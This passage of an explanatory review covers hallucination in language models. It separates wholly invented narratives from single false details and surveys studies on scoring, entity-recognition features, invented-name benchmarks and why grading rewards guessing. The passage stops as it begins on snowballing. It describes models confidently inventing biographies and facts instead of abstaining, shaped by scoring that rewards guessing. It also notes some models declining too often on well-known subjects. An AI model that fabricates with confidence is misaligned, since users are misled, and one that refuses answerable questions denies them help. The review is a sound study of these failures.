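# Whole invented narratives and single invented details in long language-model output

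## What separates an invented account from an invented detail

A large language model generates text by predicting it piece by piece, using patterns from its training text. The output reads fluently whether or not it is true. Researchers call the false parts hallucinations, a term that covers both a wrong date in an otherwise accurate biography and a biography that is entirely invented.

*Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) includes one example of an invented account and one of an invented detail, both generated by LLaMa2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. One is a biography of Matthew Perry. It identifies him as the actor who played Chandler Bing in the sitcom *Friends* and names his parents and his schools in Ottawa. In the last sentence, he attends the University of Southern California and joins the Sigma Chi fraternity. Spataru and colleagues found that Perry had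 only intended to enroll at the university, and that the same wording about the fraternity appears on his father's Wikipedia page. The rest of the biography is largely correct.

The other text, only two sentences long, is about the rugby player Steve Cummins. It describes him as a Great Britain international who played centre for Wigan and Warrington in the Super League, and for the Brisbane Broncos and the Cronulla-Sutherland Sharks in Australia's National Rugby League. Spataru and colleagues count one correct fact in it, presumably his occupation, and call the rest made up. Without the false career, the text would contain only his name and occupation.

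In a technical specification, a wrong supply voltage on a real chip's data sheet is an invented detail, while a full data sheet, with pin layout and clock speeds, for a chip that no company ever made is an invented account. With historical events, a wrong date for a real battle is an invented detail, while a description of a meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt is an invented account. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked language models to describe such a meeting, although Watt died 25 years before Nietzsche was born.

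### How a model writes, and how researchers count its claims

The same procedure produced the Perry text and the Cummins text. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it, and starts over with the slightly longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product in which each factor depends on everything before it:

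$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example that after the words "Lionel Messi is a", the token "footballer" is likely to get a high probability, because Messi appears so often in the training text. After "John Smith is a", the probabilities may be spread thinly over many occupations. The model still picks one, which becomes part of the text that every later token depends on. No step in this process checks a token against the facts. Older text generators worked from an explicit content plan, as Spataru and colleagues point out, but these models start without one.

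To say how much of a long text is true, one needs a unit smaller than the text. Even a sentence is too big: Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They split each text into atomic claims (their own term is "atomic facts"), short statements that carry one piece of information each, and checked every one against Wikipedia. Factual precision is the share of atomic claims that the source supports:

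$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[\,a \text{ is supported by } C\,]$$

Here *y* is the text, *A<sub>y</sub>* is the list of its atomic claims, and *C* is the source. The Cummins text splits into about ten atomic claims, one of which is correct, so its factual precision is about 10%.

The formula assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, that the source does not contradict itself, and that every claim counts equally. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version of the method, keeps all three assumptions. Equal weighting is awkward here because some claims in the Cummins text plainly depend on others.

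### Three tests for an invented account

An invented account is a text, or a self-contained part of one, that passes three tests:

1. Its central claims are false. A central claim is one on which most other claims in the text depend, such as who the person is, that the product exists, or that the event took place.
2. The other claims depend on the central ones, so that correcting the central claims leaves little of the rest standing.
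3. The claims agree with one another.

An invented detail is a false claim in a text whose central claims are true. An editor can correct it without rewriting the rest, as with Perry's fraternity.

This working definition has no published source, because researchers have not agreed on one. They have not agreed on how to define the wider term, "hallucination", either. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% define the word as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Of these, 23 thought researchers should keep hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, and 4 reported doing so in their own work.

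Dependence is the least familiar of the three tests, but annotators have already applied a version of it. Min and colleagues let annotators mark a claim in a biography as "irrelevant", or not worth checking, either because it had nothing to do with the prompt or because it depended on an earlier claim that was unsupported. If a film never existed, for example, there is no point in checking who directed it. The label made up 14.0% of the results for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and 8.3% of those for ChatGPT. Plain irrelevance to the prompt was rare for these two models, so most of the claims marked this way depended on an unsupported one. The published percentages show that the final score counts these claims as unsupported like any others, so it does not record the dependence.

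The Cummins text reads as a career because its details agree with one another, and nothing in the text shows that it was invented. The Super League began in 1996 and the National Rugby League in 1998, which suits a player of the 1990s and 2000s, and a Great Britain centre could well have moved between clubs of that rank.

A third biography from Spataru and colleagues is about Queen Suthida of Thailand. After the phrase "former flight attendant", the model got stuck in a loop and called her a former actress, model, beauty queen, Miss Thailand, Miss Universe and Miss World. The text contains many false claims, possibly as many as the Cummins text. But it is still about the real queen, and an editor could cross out the false claims and leave her identity, marriage and old job unchanged. The claims are therefore invented details, however many there are.

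### Borderline cases

Some texts merge two people of the same name. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average), and had five models write a biography for each name from retrieved Wikipedia passages. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man from American football. Every claim in the biography has support somewhere in Wikipedia, so its factual precision is 100%, but it leads readers to believe in a man who did not exist.

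Chiang and Lee's remedy is a modified score, D-FActScore. It groups the claims a reader would take to be about one person, finds the real person who best matches the group, and checks all the group's claims against that person's page. In their human evaluation, models that tended to merge people scored 8 to 16% lower on D-FActScore than on the ordinary FActScore.

The same procedure helps classify merged biographies under the three tests. Their text on John Hemming, a British historian and explorer of the Amazon, gives him one namesake's grammar school and another's physics degree, and its score drops from 100% to 71%. Most of the claims still fit the explorer, and the biography is correct without the borrowed schooling. The school and the degree are therefore invented details, much like Perry's fraternity, which may itself have come from his father's page. If the claims divide more evenly,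 so that no real person fits the text, it is better described as an invented account, even though each part is true of somebody. There is no sharp line between the two, but "detail" is the more useful word when most of the claims fit one real person.

An invented account can also have a real subject. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a specialist asking a question-answering system about "BVI noise", where BVI stands for blade vortex interaction. The system expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem", which does not match the letters, and went on to discuss monopole terms, although BVI noise involves dipole terms. The explanation was internally consistent but wrong, and it followed from a false claim about what BVI noise is, so the answer passes all three tests.

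Some texts begin with something true and continue with falsehoods, a pattern common enough that Spataru and colleagues built a score to measure it. The Cummins text is one of these. The distinction here depends on whether the true opening identifies the subject. "Rugby player" fits thousands of people, and only the false clubs and international caps specify which one the text describes. But the opening about Queen Suthida identifies exactly one person, so the later falsehoods are errors about her.

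A long biography can also contain both kinds of failure. Suppose an otherwise correct biography of a real botanist includes three paragraphs on an expedition that never took place, with a ship, named companions and a date of return. The biography's central claims are true, but those paragraphs have their own central claim, that the expedition took place, and the ship, the companions and the date all depend on it. They are an invented account inside an otherwise true text, which is why the definition includes the words "or a self-contained part of one".

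### An early count of wholly false passages

Hardly anyone has counted invented accounts as such. The nearest thing is an annotation by Manakul and colleagues, and it is history by now: the model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that was state of the art when they did the work. They took 238 subjects from a collection of Wikipedia biographies, drawing only on the longest fifth of the articles to avoid very obscure ones. They then had the model write a Wikipedia passage about each. Annotators sorted the resulting 1,908 sentences as follows:

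| Label | Meaning | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inaccurate | Entirely hallucinated, unrelated to the topic | 761 | 39.9% |
| Minor inaccurate | Some false information, but related to the topic | 631 | 33.1% |
| Accurate | The information is correct | 516 | 27.0% |

Two annotators labelled 201 of the sentences. Their agreement was moderate on the three labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.595, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and higher on whether a sentence was factual (0.748). So the annotators found it harder to tell a major inaccuracy from a minor one than to tell true from false. When they disagreed, the worse label was kept, which slightly raises the share of major inaccuracies.

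The way the sentences cluster within passages is more informative than the shares. Manakul and colleagues gave each passage the average of its sentence scores, with 0 for accurate, 0.5 for a minor inaccuracy and 1 for a major one. There was a large peak at exactly 1.0, where every sentence is a major inaccuracy. The researchers called this "total hallucination", meaning that the passages were unrelated to the real subject and "entirely fabricated by the LLM".

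Chance alone would not be expected to produce that peak. The passages average eight sentences. If each sentence independently had a 39.9% chance of being a major inaccuracy, all eight would be major inaccuracies in roughly 0.06% of passages, and we would expect to find none among 238. A large peak means that whether a sentence is false depends on something about the passage as a whole.

The sentences in a wholly false passage may depend on each other, with one false claim about who the person is leading to the rest. It is equally possible that the model had little usable information on some subjects and got each sentence wrong separately. The labels can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because annotators recorded whether a sentence had to do with the real subject, not whether it relied on the sentence before. The peak is therefore good evidence that wholly false passages form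 a distinct group, but weak evidence about why their sentences are all false.

### What the taxonomies record

Researchers have classified hallucinations in many ways, nearly all of which apply to single claims. The oldest division comes from tasks with a source document, such as summarisation. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one, according to the recent survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), adds content that the source cannot verify. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar distinction to open questions. A factual contradiction conflicts with something on record, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with the telephone. A factual fabrication has no record to conflict with, as when a model reports that the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", a species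 that never existed.

A claim is a fabrication if no one can look it up, which has little to do with how much else depends on it. A fabrication can therefore be a single detail, such as a nonexistent prize in a real chemist's biography, which an editor can delete in a second. *HALO* (2023), a formal vocabulary of hallucination types, can make fabrication seem to mean only a whole invented account, because its example is a detailed history of dragons on Earth. The wrong meaning of BVI is not a fabrication, because it contradicts the engineering literature, yet the whole explanation depended on it.

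*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer classification, with 11 types. These include the "fabricated entity", something new with no basis in the world, and the "fictional attribution", an unverifiable claim about something real. As defined, these two look much like the contrast between Cummins's career and Perry's fraternity. In practice, the labels are applied to marked passages, and the way the training examples were made favours details. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o alter correct outputs to include an error of the required type, so the resulting texts are mostly sound, with something false inserted.

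Errors are usually labelled by stretch of text, which is sensible when one response may contain several independent errors. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers with 22 detailed error types, assigns them this way for that reason. Contradiction made up 58.9% of its marked stretches and fabrication 11.1%. The errors in an invented account are not independent, and counting them separately would turn the account into a handful of unconnected fabrications and contradictions. Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues each have a type for text that contradicts itself, but neither has one for text that is false throughout and internally consistent.

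Ravichander and colleagues sort by origin instead. They take single false claims from model output and search the training text, or a likely stand-in for it:

- Type A: the correct fact was there, and the model still got it wrong.
- Type B: an incorrect fact was there, or a correct one that the model took out of context.
- Type C: neither was there, and the model over-generalised.

These types do not match the distinction between account and detail. Details such as wrong colleges for US senators were often type A in the Llama models, since the right college was commonly available. Imaginary meetings between historical figures were seldom type B, but software packages missing from the public Python index often were. Up to 72% of one model's invented package names appeared somewhere in the text searched, for instance as a file inside a private project. Establishing that something does not exist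 therefore does not establish that the model made it up from nothing, and neither finding shows whether the rest of an answer was built on the error.

The clinical term "confabulation" originally meant a false narrative that fills a gap in memory. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist when they ask the same question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. A single wrong birth year can therefore be a confabulation, while an elaborate false story is not one if the model answers correctly when the user rewords the question.

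Machine translation research has paid the most attention to the size of hallucinations. For *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), professional translators graded output in 18 translation directions. A word-level hallucination has one or two words with no counterpart in the source, a partial one has at least three, and a full one consists entirely of such words, except perhaps one or two. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) distinguishes "strongly" from "fully" detached translations. In one example, a German complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm became a description of a hotel in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station. This is strong detachment because the translation kept the city. In a fully detached example, an invitation to open the windows and breathe deeply became praise for the friendly staff.

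Guerreiro and colleagues picked out 3,415 translations that seemed likely to be bad, and found 118 fully detached from the source, 90 strongly detached and 1,073 with lesser errors. They count a mistranslated name or date, the closest equivalent to an invented detail, as a lesser error rather than a hallucination. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) makes a similar distinction and does not count "locally unfaithful" translations as hallucinations. There is some evidence that the two kinds of error really differ. In Guerreiro and colleagues' data, COMET-QE, a tool that estimates translation quality without a reference translation, did well on lesser errors but caught fewer than half as many hallucinations as simple measures of the translating model's uncertainty did.

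It is doubtful how far this applies to long factual text. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) warns that hallucinations in translation are unlike those in other text generation, and much rarer. A single translated sentence also has little room for claims that depend on one another. A grade based on the number of affected words would put the text on Queen Suthida near the top of the scale, although its subject is real and correctly identified.

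## How an invented account starts: answering about an unknown subject

An invented account usually starts when training has left a model with little or no information about a name, and the model answers anyway instead of abstaining. Abstaining means replying "I don't know" or that the subject does not seem to exist. For example, the model that wrote that Steve Cummins played for Wigan and Warrington could have answered that it had no information about him.

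### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which every layer of the network updates. A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself. To find parts that do, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations *x* as a sum of directions, only a few of which are in use at any one time:

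$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j$$

Each direction *d<sub>j</sub>* is a feature, *a<sub>j</sub>(x)* is its strength at that token, and *b* is a constant. Some features track something recognisable, such as the sentiment of a passage.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that track whether a model can recall facts about a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Google's open model Gemma 2 complete facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between. They then worked out how often each feature was active on the last token of the name in each group, and took the difference:

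$$s_j^{\text{unknown}}=f_j^{\text{unknown}}-f_j^{\text{known}}$$

A score near 1 means the feature is active on nearly all unknown names and hardly any known ones. Swapping the two terms gives the score for known names. The chosen feature was the one with the highest minimum score across the four types of name, to avoid picking one that only works for, say, obscure basketball players.

Ferrando and colleagues found a general feature for known names and another for unknown names. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, the unknown-name feature is active on an invented basketball player (Wilson Brown), film ("20 Angry Men") and Beatles song ("Turquoise Submarine"), and even on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The best features of this kind are in the middle layers. They also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name feature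 was active more often on these, and the known-name feature less often.

A feature can track something without having any effect on the answer, so they also changed its strength while the model was running. This is called steering, and it amounts to adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations:

$$x^{\text{new}}=x+\alpha\,d_j$$

The researchers asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names for each type. The model normally declines some of these questions. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, it declined almost all of them, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. When they edited the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the feature's direction, it declined far fewer questions than the unedited model.

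The unmodified model declined when asked about Wilson Brown, but it invented information about him when Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the known-name feature. Refusals fell only slightly on average, however, so the experiment is better evidence that the unknown-name feature controls declining than that the known-name feature controls inventing. The researchers strengthened the feature by about twice the usual size of the activations. Because this was a large change, they also tested ten random features at the same strength for comparison. Effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

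They also found part of how the features act. Attention heads move information from one token to another. Early heads gather the parts of a name into its last token, and later heads move facts from there to the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. These later heads attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature makes them attend less to known names too. If a model answers in this state, it presumably draws less on the name and more on the rest of the prompt, such as the question being about a player.

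This doesn't mean that a model can report what it has information about. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 a yes-or-no question about whether it was sure it knew a player or film that was unknown to it, and it leaned towards yes. Their features had only a small effect on that answer.

### Declining by default

Ferrando and colleagues found their features in the base model, which has only learned to continue text, but the same features control refusals in the chat model. Later training seems to have reused a distinction the base model already made.

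Without chat formatting, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, continues the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". This is a sensible continuation, because a sport nearly always follows such words and the model has no information about Batkin to narrow down which one. If a user asks the same thing in a chat, the model responds with an apology and a statement that it has no definite record of him.

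In a chat, a group of features that promote declining to answer is active by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen their effect. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates different features that suppress the tendency to decline, and the model answers "basketball". The model therefore abstains unless something in the question looks familiar enough, and it does not need to detect that it lacks information to do so.

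Interventions mostly support this account. Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question makes the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes makes it produce words such as "Hypothetical" instead of an answer.

A model can therefore begin to invent when it recognises a name but has no answer to the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent deep-learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less prominent researcher.

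The default thus prevents invention better for names that are unfamiliar to the model than for names that appeared a few times in its training data. Cummins may be a name of the second kind, although nobody has traced the features behind that text, and a different model wrote it. The Karpathy answer is only an invented detail, since Karpathy is real and the model placed him in the right field. An invented account would take a further request, such as asking how he came to write the paper.

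This mechanism does not fully explain even short answers. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude 3.5 Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have a visible effect. The experiments on Gemma, Llama and Claude also all concern single facts, such as a sport or a title, so they explain why a model begins an answer but not what happens over the next ten sentences.

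### A benchmark of things that do not exist

Measuring how often models answer when they should abstain requires questions for which abstaining is always right. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, made 62,411 such questions by inventing 36,901 technical terms and some 25,500 names of events, places and creative works.

The invented terms recombine parts of real medical, scientific and legal vocabulary. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule", which replaces "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to give "entermolecule chemistry". The invented names combine a phrase that recurs within a category with a rarer word from the same category. Among historical events, the recurring phrase "Battle for" and the rarer word "Wagner" give the "Battle for Wagner".

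They then searched for each result in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, books, academic papers and other sources, and kept only those with no exact match in any of four styles of capitalisation. Two fluent English speakers rated a sample of the inventions, alongside rare real terms and names, for plausibility and specificity. The invented terms did not differ significantly from real ones. The invented names were about as plausible as real ones but less specific, scoring 2.64 against 3.62 on a five-point scale. The raters hardly agreed on how plausible the terms were (a kappa of 0.056), so those ratings are weak evidence.

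The search also cannot prove that a question has no sensible answer. There may be no battle called exactly "Battle for Wagner", but Union troops attacked Fort Wagner in South Carolina in 1863, and a model might reasonably interpret the question as being about that attack. The scoring partly allows for this. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether each response abstains, and it counts doubt, a request for context or an answer to a corrected question as abstention. A response that suggested Fort Wagner as the likely meaning would therefore pass, but one that described the attack under the wrong name without comment would count as a hallucination. Jung and Gonen found that, on 120 responses, the judge agreed with four human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

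The hallucination rate is the share of responses that do not abstain. It does not depend on a response's length or coherence, so it measures how often an invented account could begin rather than how many there are. But a response that treats an invented thing as real has a false central claim, which most measures of hallucination do not record.

### What happens when the question assumes that the thing exists

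Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions covering the entire benchmark. On average, they failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether a subject existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant or referred to. The averages work out to about 29% for questions about places and about 22% for questions about dates.

The rates behind these averages vary greatly by model. Across all four question types, the rate was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 33.9% for Mistral 7B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma 3's rate on questions about meaning was 86.7%. Without Gemma 3, the two headline averages fall to about 10% and 23%, so the gap between them does not depend on that model.

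Jung and Gonen tested more models on a subset of 1,060 terms and 1,200 names. These are some of the hallucination rates for the names, in per cent:

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.0 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 15.2 | 66.8 | 48.5 | 64.0 |
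| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |

GPT-OSS 20B is the clearest case. It almost always denied that an invented name was real when asked directly, but it gave a location four times out of five when asked where the thing was or took place. Asking for a location assumes that the thing exists, and the model answered as if it did. Users make the same assumption without meaning to when they ask for a biography or a product description.

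Presupposition cannot be the full explanation, because questions about dates equally presuppose that the subject exists, yet Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer of them than of the direct questions. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions with a narrow range of acceptable answers are harder to answer vaguely. Consistent with this, their additional questions about a term's origin, uses and relatives led to more invention than questions about dates and places.

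Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest proprietary model in the test, fits the pattern for terms. It accepted 2.8% of invented terms when asked whether they existed and 35.0% when asked what they meant. For names, the type of question made practically no difference, and the model accepted nearly three in ten invented names even when asked whether they existed. The results from the six small models may therefore be misleading about how much asking about existence first would help.

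One of the invented accidents was the "Delta Air train crash". When asked where it happened, Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and added that it was also known as the "North Tarrytown train disaster". This is already a small invented account, since the town and the second name both depend on the crash having happened. Mistral 7B wrote that the crash was not widely known, but then described a collision of a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017.

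Because of hedges like Mistral's, Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions by hand. In 35.9% of them, the model made specific claims about something related. When checked against the web, about half of those responses (17.2% of all 64) contained something false or nonexistent. A model can therefore abstain from inventing an account of the subject it was asked about and still invent a detail, or even begin a different invented account. All of these abstentions count as successes in the hallucination rate.

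### Larger models, specialised models and models that reason

Larger models are not consistently better at abstaining, even though they recall more and so have more to compare a strange name with. When asked what an invented name referred to, the Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters failed to abstain 31.0% of the time and the one with 14 billion only 9.9%, but the one with 32 billion failed 23.5% of the time. Its failure rate for places, 43.1%, was higher than the smallest model's. Llama's failure rate for places also rose, from 3.7% at 8 billion parameters to 36.2% at 70 billion.

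Jung and Gonen don't have an explanation for this. One possibility, suggested by the Karpathy example, is that larger models partly recognize more names, including invented names made from real parts. Nobody has tested this on these models, and differences in how the developers trained each size could equally explain the numbers.

Specialised training did not reliably help either. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, almost halved the hallucination rate on invented medical terms, from 90.1% to 47.2%, but BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral 7B, raised it from 66.8% to 76.0%. On invented legal terms, SaulLM, a legal version of the same Mistral model, raised the rate from 63.8% to 89.7%.

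GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1, which write out a chain of reasoning before the answer, did well on questions about existence and badly on everything else, as their rows show. But longer reasoning does not necessarily make results worse. When GPT-OSS reasoned at a medium level instead of a low one, its rates improved, for example falling from 54.8% to 41.0% on the meaning of terms. This comparison includes only finished responses, though, and at the medium level the model often ran into the length limit. For questions about the place of a term, it finished only 24.5% of its responses, against almost all at the low level. If the questions it left unfinished are the ones it would most often have answered wrongly, the medium-level rates look better than they should. At the high level it finished so few responses that Jung and Gonen give no rates.

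### From invented names to rare ones

People seldom ask about invented terms like "entermolecule chemistry", so the benchmark matters more if models treat rare real things the same way. Jung and Gonen tested this with terms and names that occur no more than 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subset, the abstention rate for invented things had a correlation of 0.755 with the rate for rare things, but only 0.322 with the rate for common things, which occur at least 500 times.

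This correlation is good evidence that invented and rare names affect a model's willingness to answer in a similar way. It is weaker evidence about falsehood, because an answer about a rare thing, unlike one about an invented thing, may be right. Part of the correlation must also come from general caution. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most often on invented things, but they also tended to abstain more on common ones, where abstaining is unhelpful.

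The benchmark tests models without web search. Jung and Gonen noticed that in the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, searching often helps the model abstain, probably because it finds nothing. They expect less benefit for rare terms that do return a few results, for languages other than English, and for hospitals or security agencies whose rules forbid searching.

The most direct evidence on little-known real people is a small test by one of them, the software researcher Martin Monperrus. For *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 33 models for his biography between April 2025 and February 2026 and counted the false claims. He could check the claims without a source. He has no known namesakes, so a wrong claim cannot be about another Martin Monperrus.

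Thirteen of the models made no false claims, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The others ranged from one false claim to ten or more. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 made no false claims but the later GPT-5.1 made two, and Gemini 2.0 Flash made none but the much newer Gemini 3 Pro made four.

Most of the mistakes are invented details. Grok 4 had nine, including the wrong doctoral supervisor, several awards and a hobby of photography, but it still described a recognisable Martin Monperrus. GPT-OSS 20B, which did very badly on invented places, produced what Monperrus calls a "complete fabrication" with an invented timeline. So the same little-known name can lead to invented details or a wholly invented account, depending on the model. The mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku would allow for this, since a name can be familiar enough for a model to start answering whether the model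 has learned most of the person's career or nothing about it.

A test with one person and one prompt can't establish a rate, and it measures false claims rather than how often models decline to answer. Short answers have fewer chances to be wrong, and GPT-5 nano, which made no false claims, gave the shortest. Qwen3-235B replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus accepts this as true but considers it a different kind of failure, because the model told the user nothing. Models released since February 2026 may do better or worse than these, so neither his counts nor Jung and Gonen's rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro should be used as estimates for them.

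### Why guessing pays

Developers could in principle train a model to abstain whenever it lacks information, and some do train for this. Ferrando and colleagues point out that Google included examples in Gemma 2's training that encourage the model to decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way the field grades its models discourages abstaining.

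Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* for answering and zero for abstaining, so abstaining is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 times, has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

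The calculation changes if wrong answers cost something. Suppose that a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a mistake costs three points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them gave no credit at all for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a "fair" answer with hallucinations in it.

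This arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it is less certain that it explains how a given model behaves, since a benchmark affects a model only as far as its developers train or select for the score. Jung and Gonen's results suggest that developers have considerable freedom. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were subject to much the same public leaderboards, yet one made things up ten times as often as the other.

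The argument also has a gap in its treatment of long texts. Kalai and colleagues have single questions in mind, and they count a biography as one error if it contains at least one falsehood. The Perry and Cummins biographies would then get the same mark, and a model that had made one mistake would lose nothing by making more. Kalai and colleagues concede that counting degrees of hallucination would be natural in such a case.

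### Facts that appear once in training

Language models would make some errors even if no one graded them. Kalai and colleagues prove this for base models and for what they call arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from any pattern. Their main example is birthdays. A person's name and profession don't reveal their date of birth, so a model can reliably give the date only if it appeared in the training data.

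The proof uses the singleton rate, *sr*, which is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. An idea of Alan Turing's explains why this number matters. If many items in a sample turn up only once, there are probably many more that have not turned up at all. Naturalists reason in the same way when half the species in a morning's catch are represented by a single insect. People whose birthday occurs once in the training text, perhaps in an obituary, thus indicate how many others have a birthday that never occurs. With *N* training examples, the error rate of the model satisfies, with a probability of at least 99%,

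$$\text{err}\;\ge\; sr-\delta-\frac{2}{m}-r(N),\qquad r(N)=\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}$$

Here *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions, which is 364 for birthdays, and *δ* measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. With a billion examples, 2/*m* and *r(N)* add up to about one percentage point. If 20% of the examples are singletons, a well-calibrated model will therefore get at least about 19% of such questions wrong. With only a million examples, *r(N)* alone is nearly 12 points, so the lower bound on the error rate is much weaker.

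Hallucination is avoidable despite the bound. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and replies "I don't know" to all others never makes a mistake. It is badly calibrated in the formula's sense, so *δ* is large and the bound is weak. Ordinary pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, so the result applies to base models. Further training may have moved chat models away from calibration, with good or bad effects.

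The bound makes the first false claim about a subject like Cummins unsurprising. A minor player's clubs and dates may each occur once or not at all in the training text, and a base model that has to write something will often get them wrong. But the theorem is about separate facts, since Kalai and colleagues assume that the correct answer to each question is drawn at random, independently of all the others. A person's club and the league it plays in could not be arbitrary facts in this sense, because knowing one helps you predict the other.

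An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has even less room for such links. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this version has no prompts and no notion of truth based on meaning. A statement is a fact if it belongs to the source of the training text and a hallucination otherwise. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, whether that statement is one wrong date or a complete imaginary life.

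If the errors in a long text were independent, they should often clash. A false career might put a rugby player in a league that did not exist in his day, or in two countries in the same season. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, the errors within each answer fit together. They asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none got the title or the year right. DeepSeek's answer was "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", at Harvard in 2005, and Llama's was "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", at MIT in 2007. These answers contradict each other, as one would expect of guesses. Yet each is a believable dissertation for a researcher in his field, at a university where he could have written it. The singleton bound does not explain why the parts of a wrong answer match so well.

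## How one false claim leads to the next

The parts of each wrong answer about Kalai's dissertation were consistent with each other, possibly because the first error caused the later ones. Researchers call this error propagation, or snowballing. Alternatively, the model may have so little information about the subject that it would get each claim wrong whatever came before.

The two explanations predict different results if someone corrects the text partway through. Suppose an editor had replaced the first false club in the Cummins text with a true one and let the model continue from there. If errors propagate, the rest of the career should have been more accurate. If the model had no information about Cummins, it should have kept inventing details much as before.

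### False claims in defence of a wrong answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave snowballing its name. They tested GPT-4 and the ChatGPT of the time, both of which are history now, on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is this number prime? (It always was.)
- Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? (None did.)
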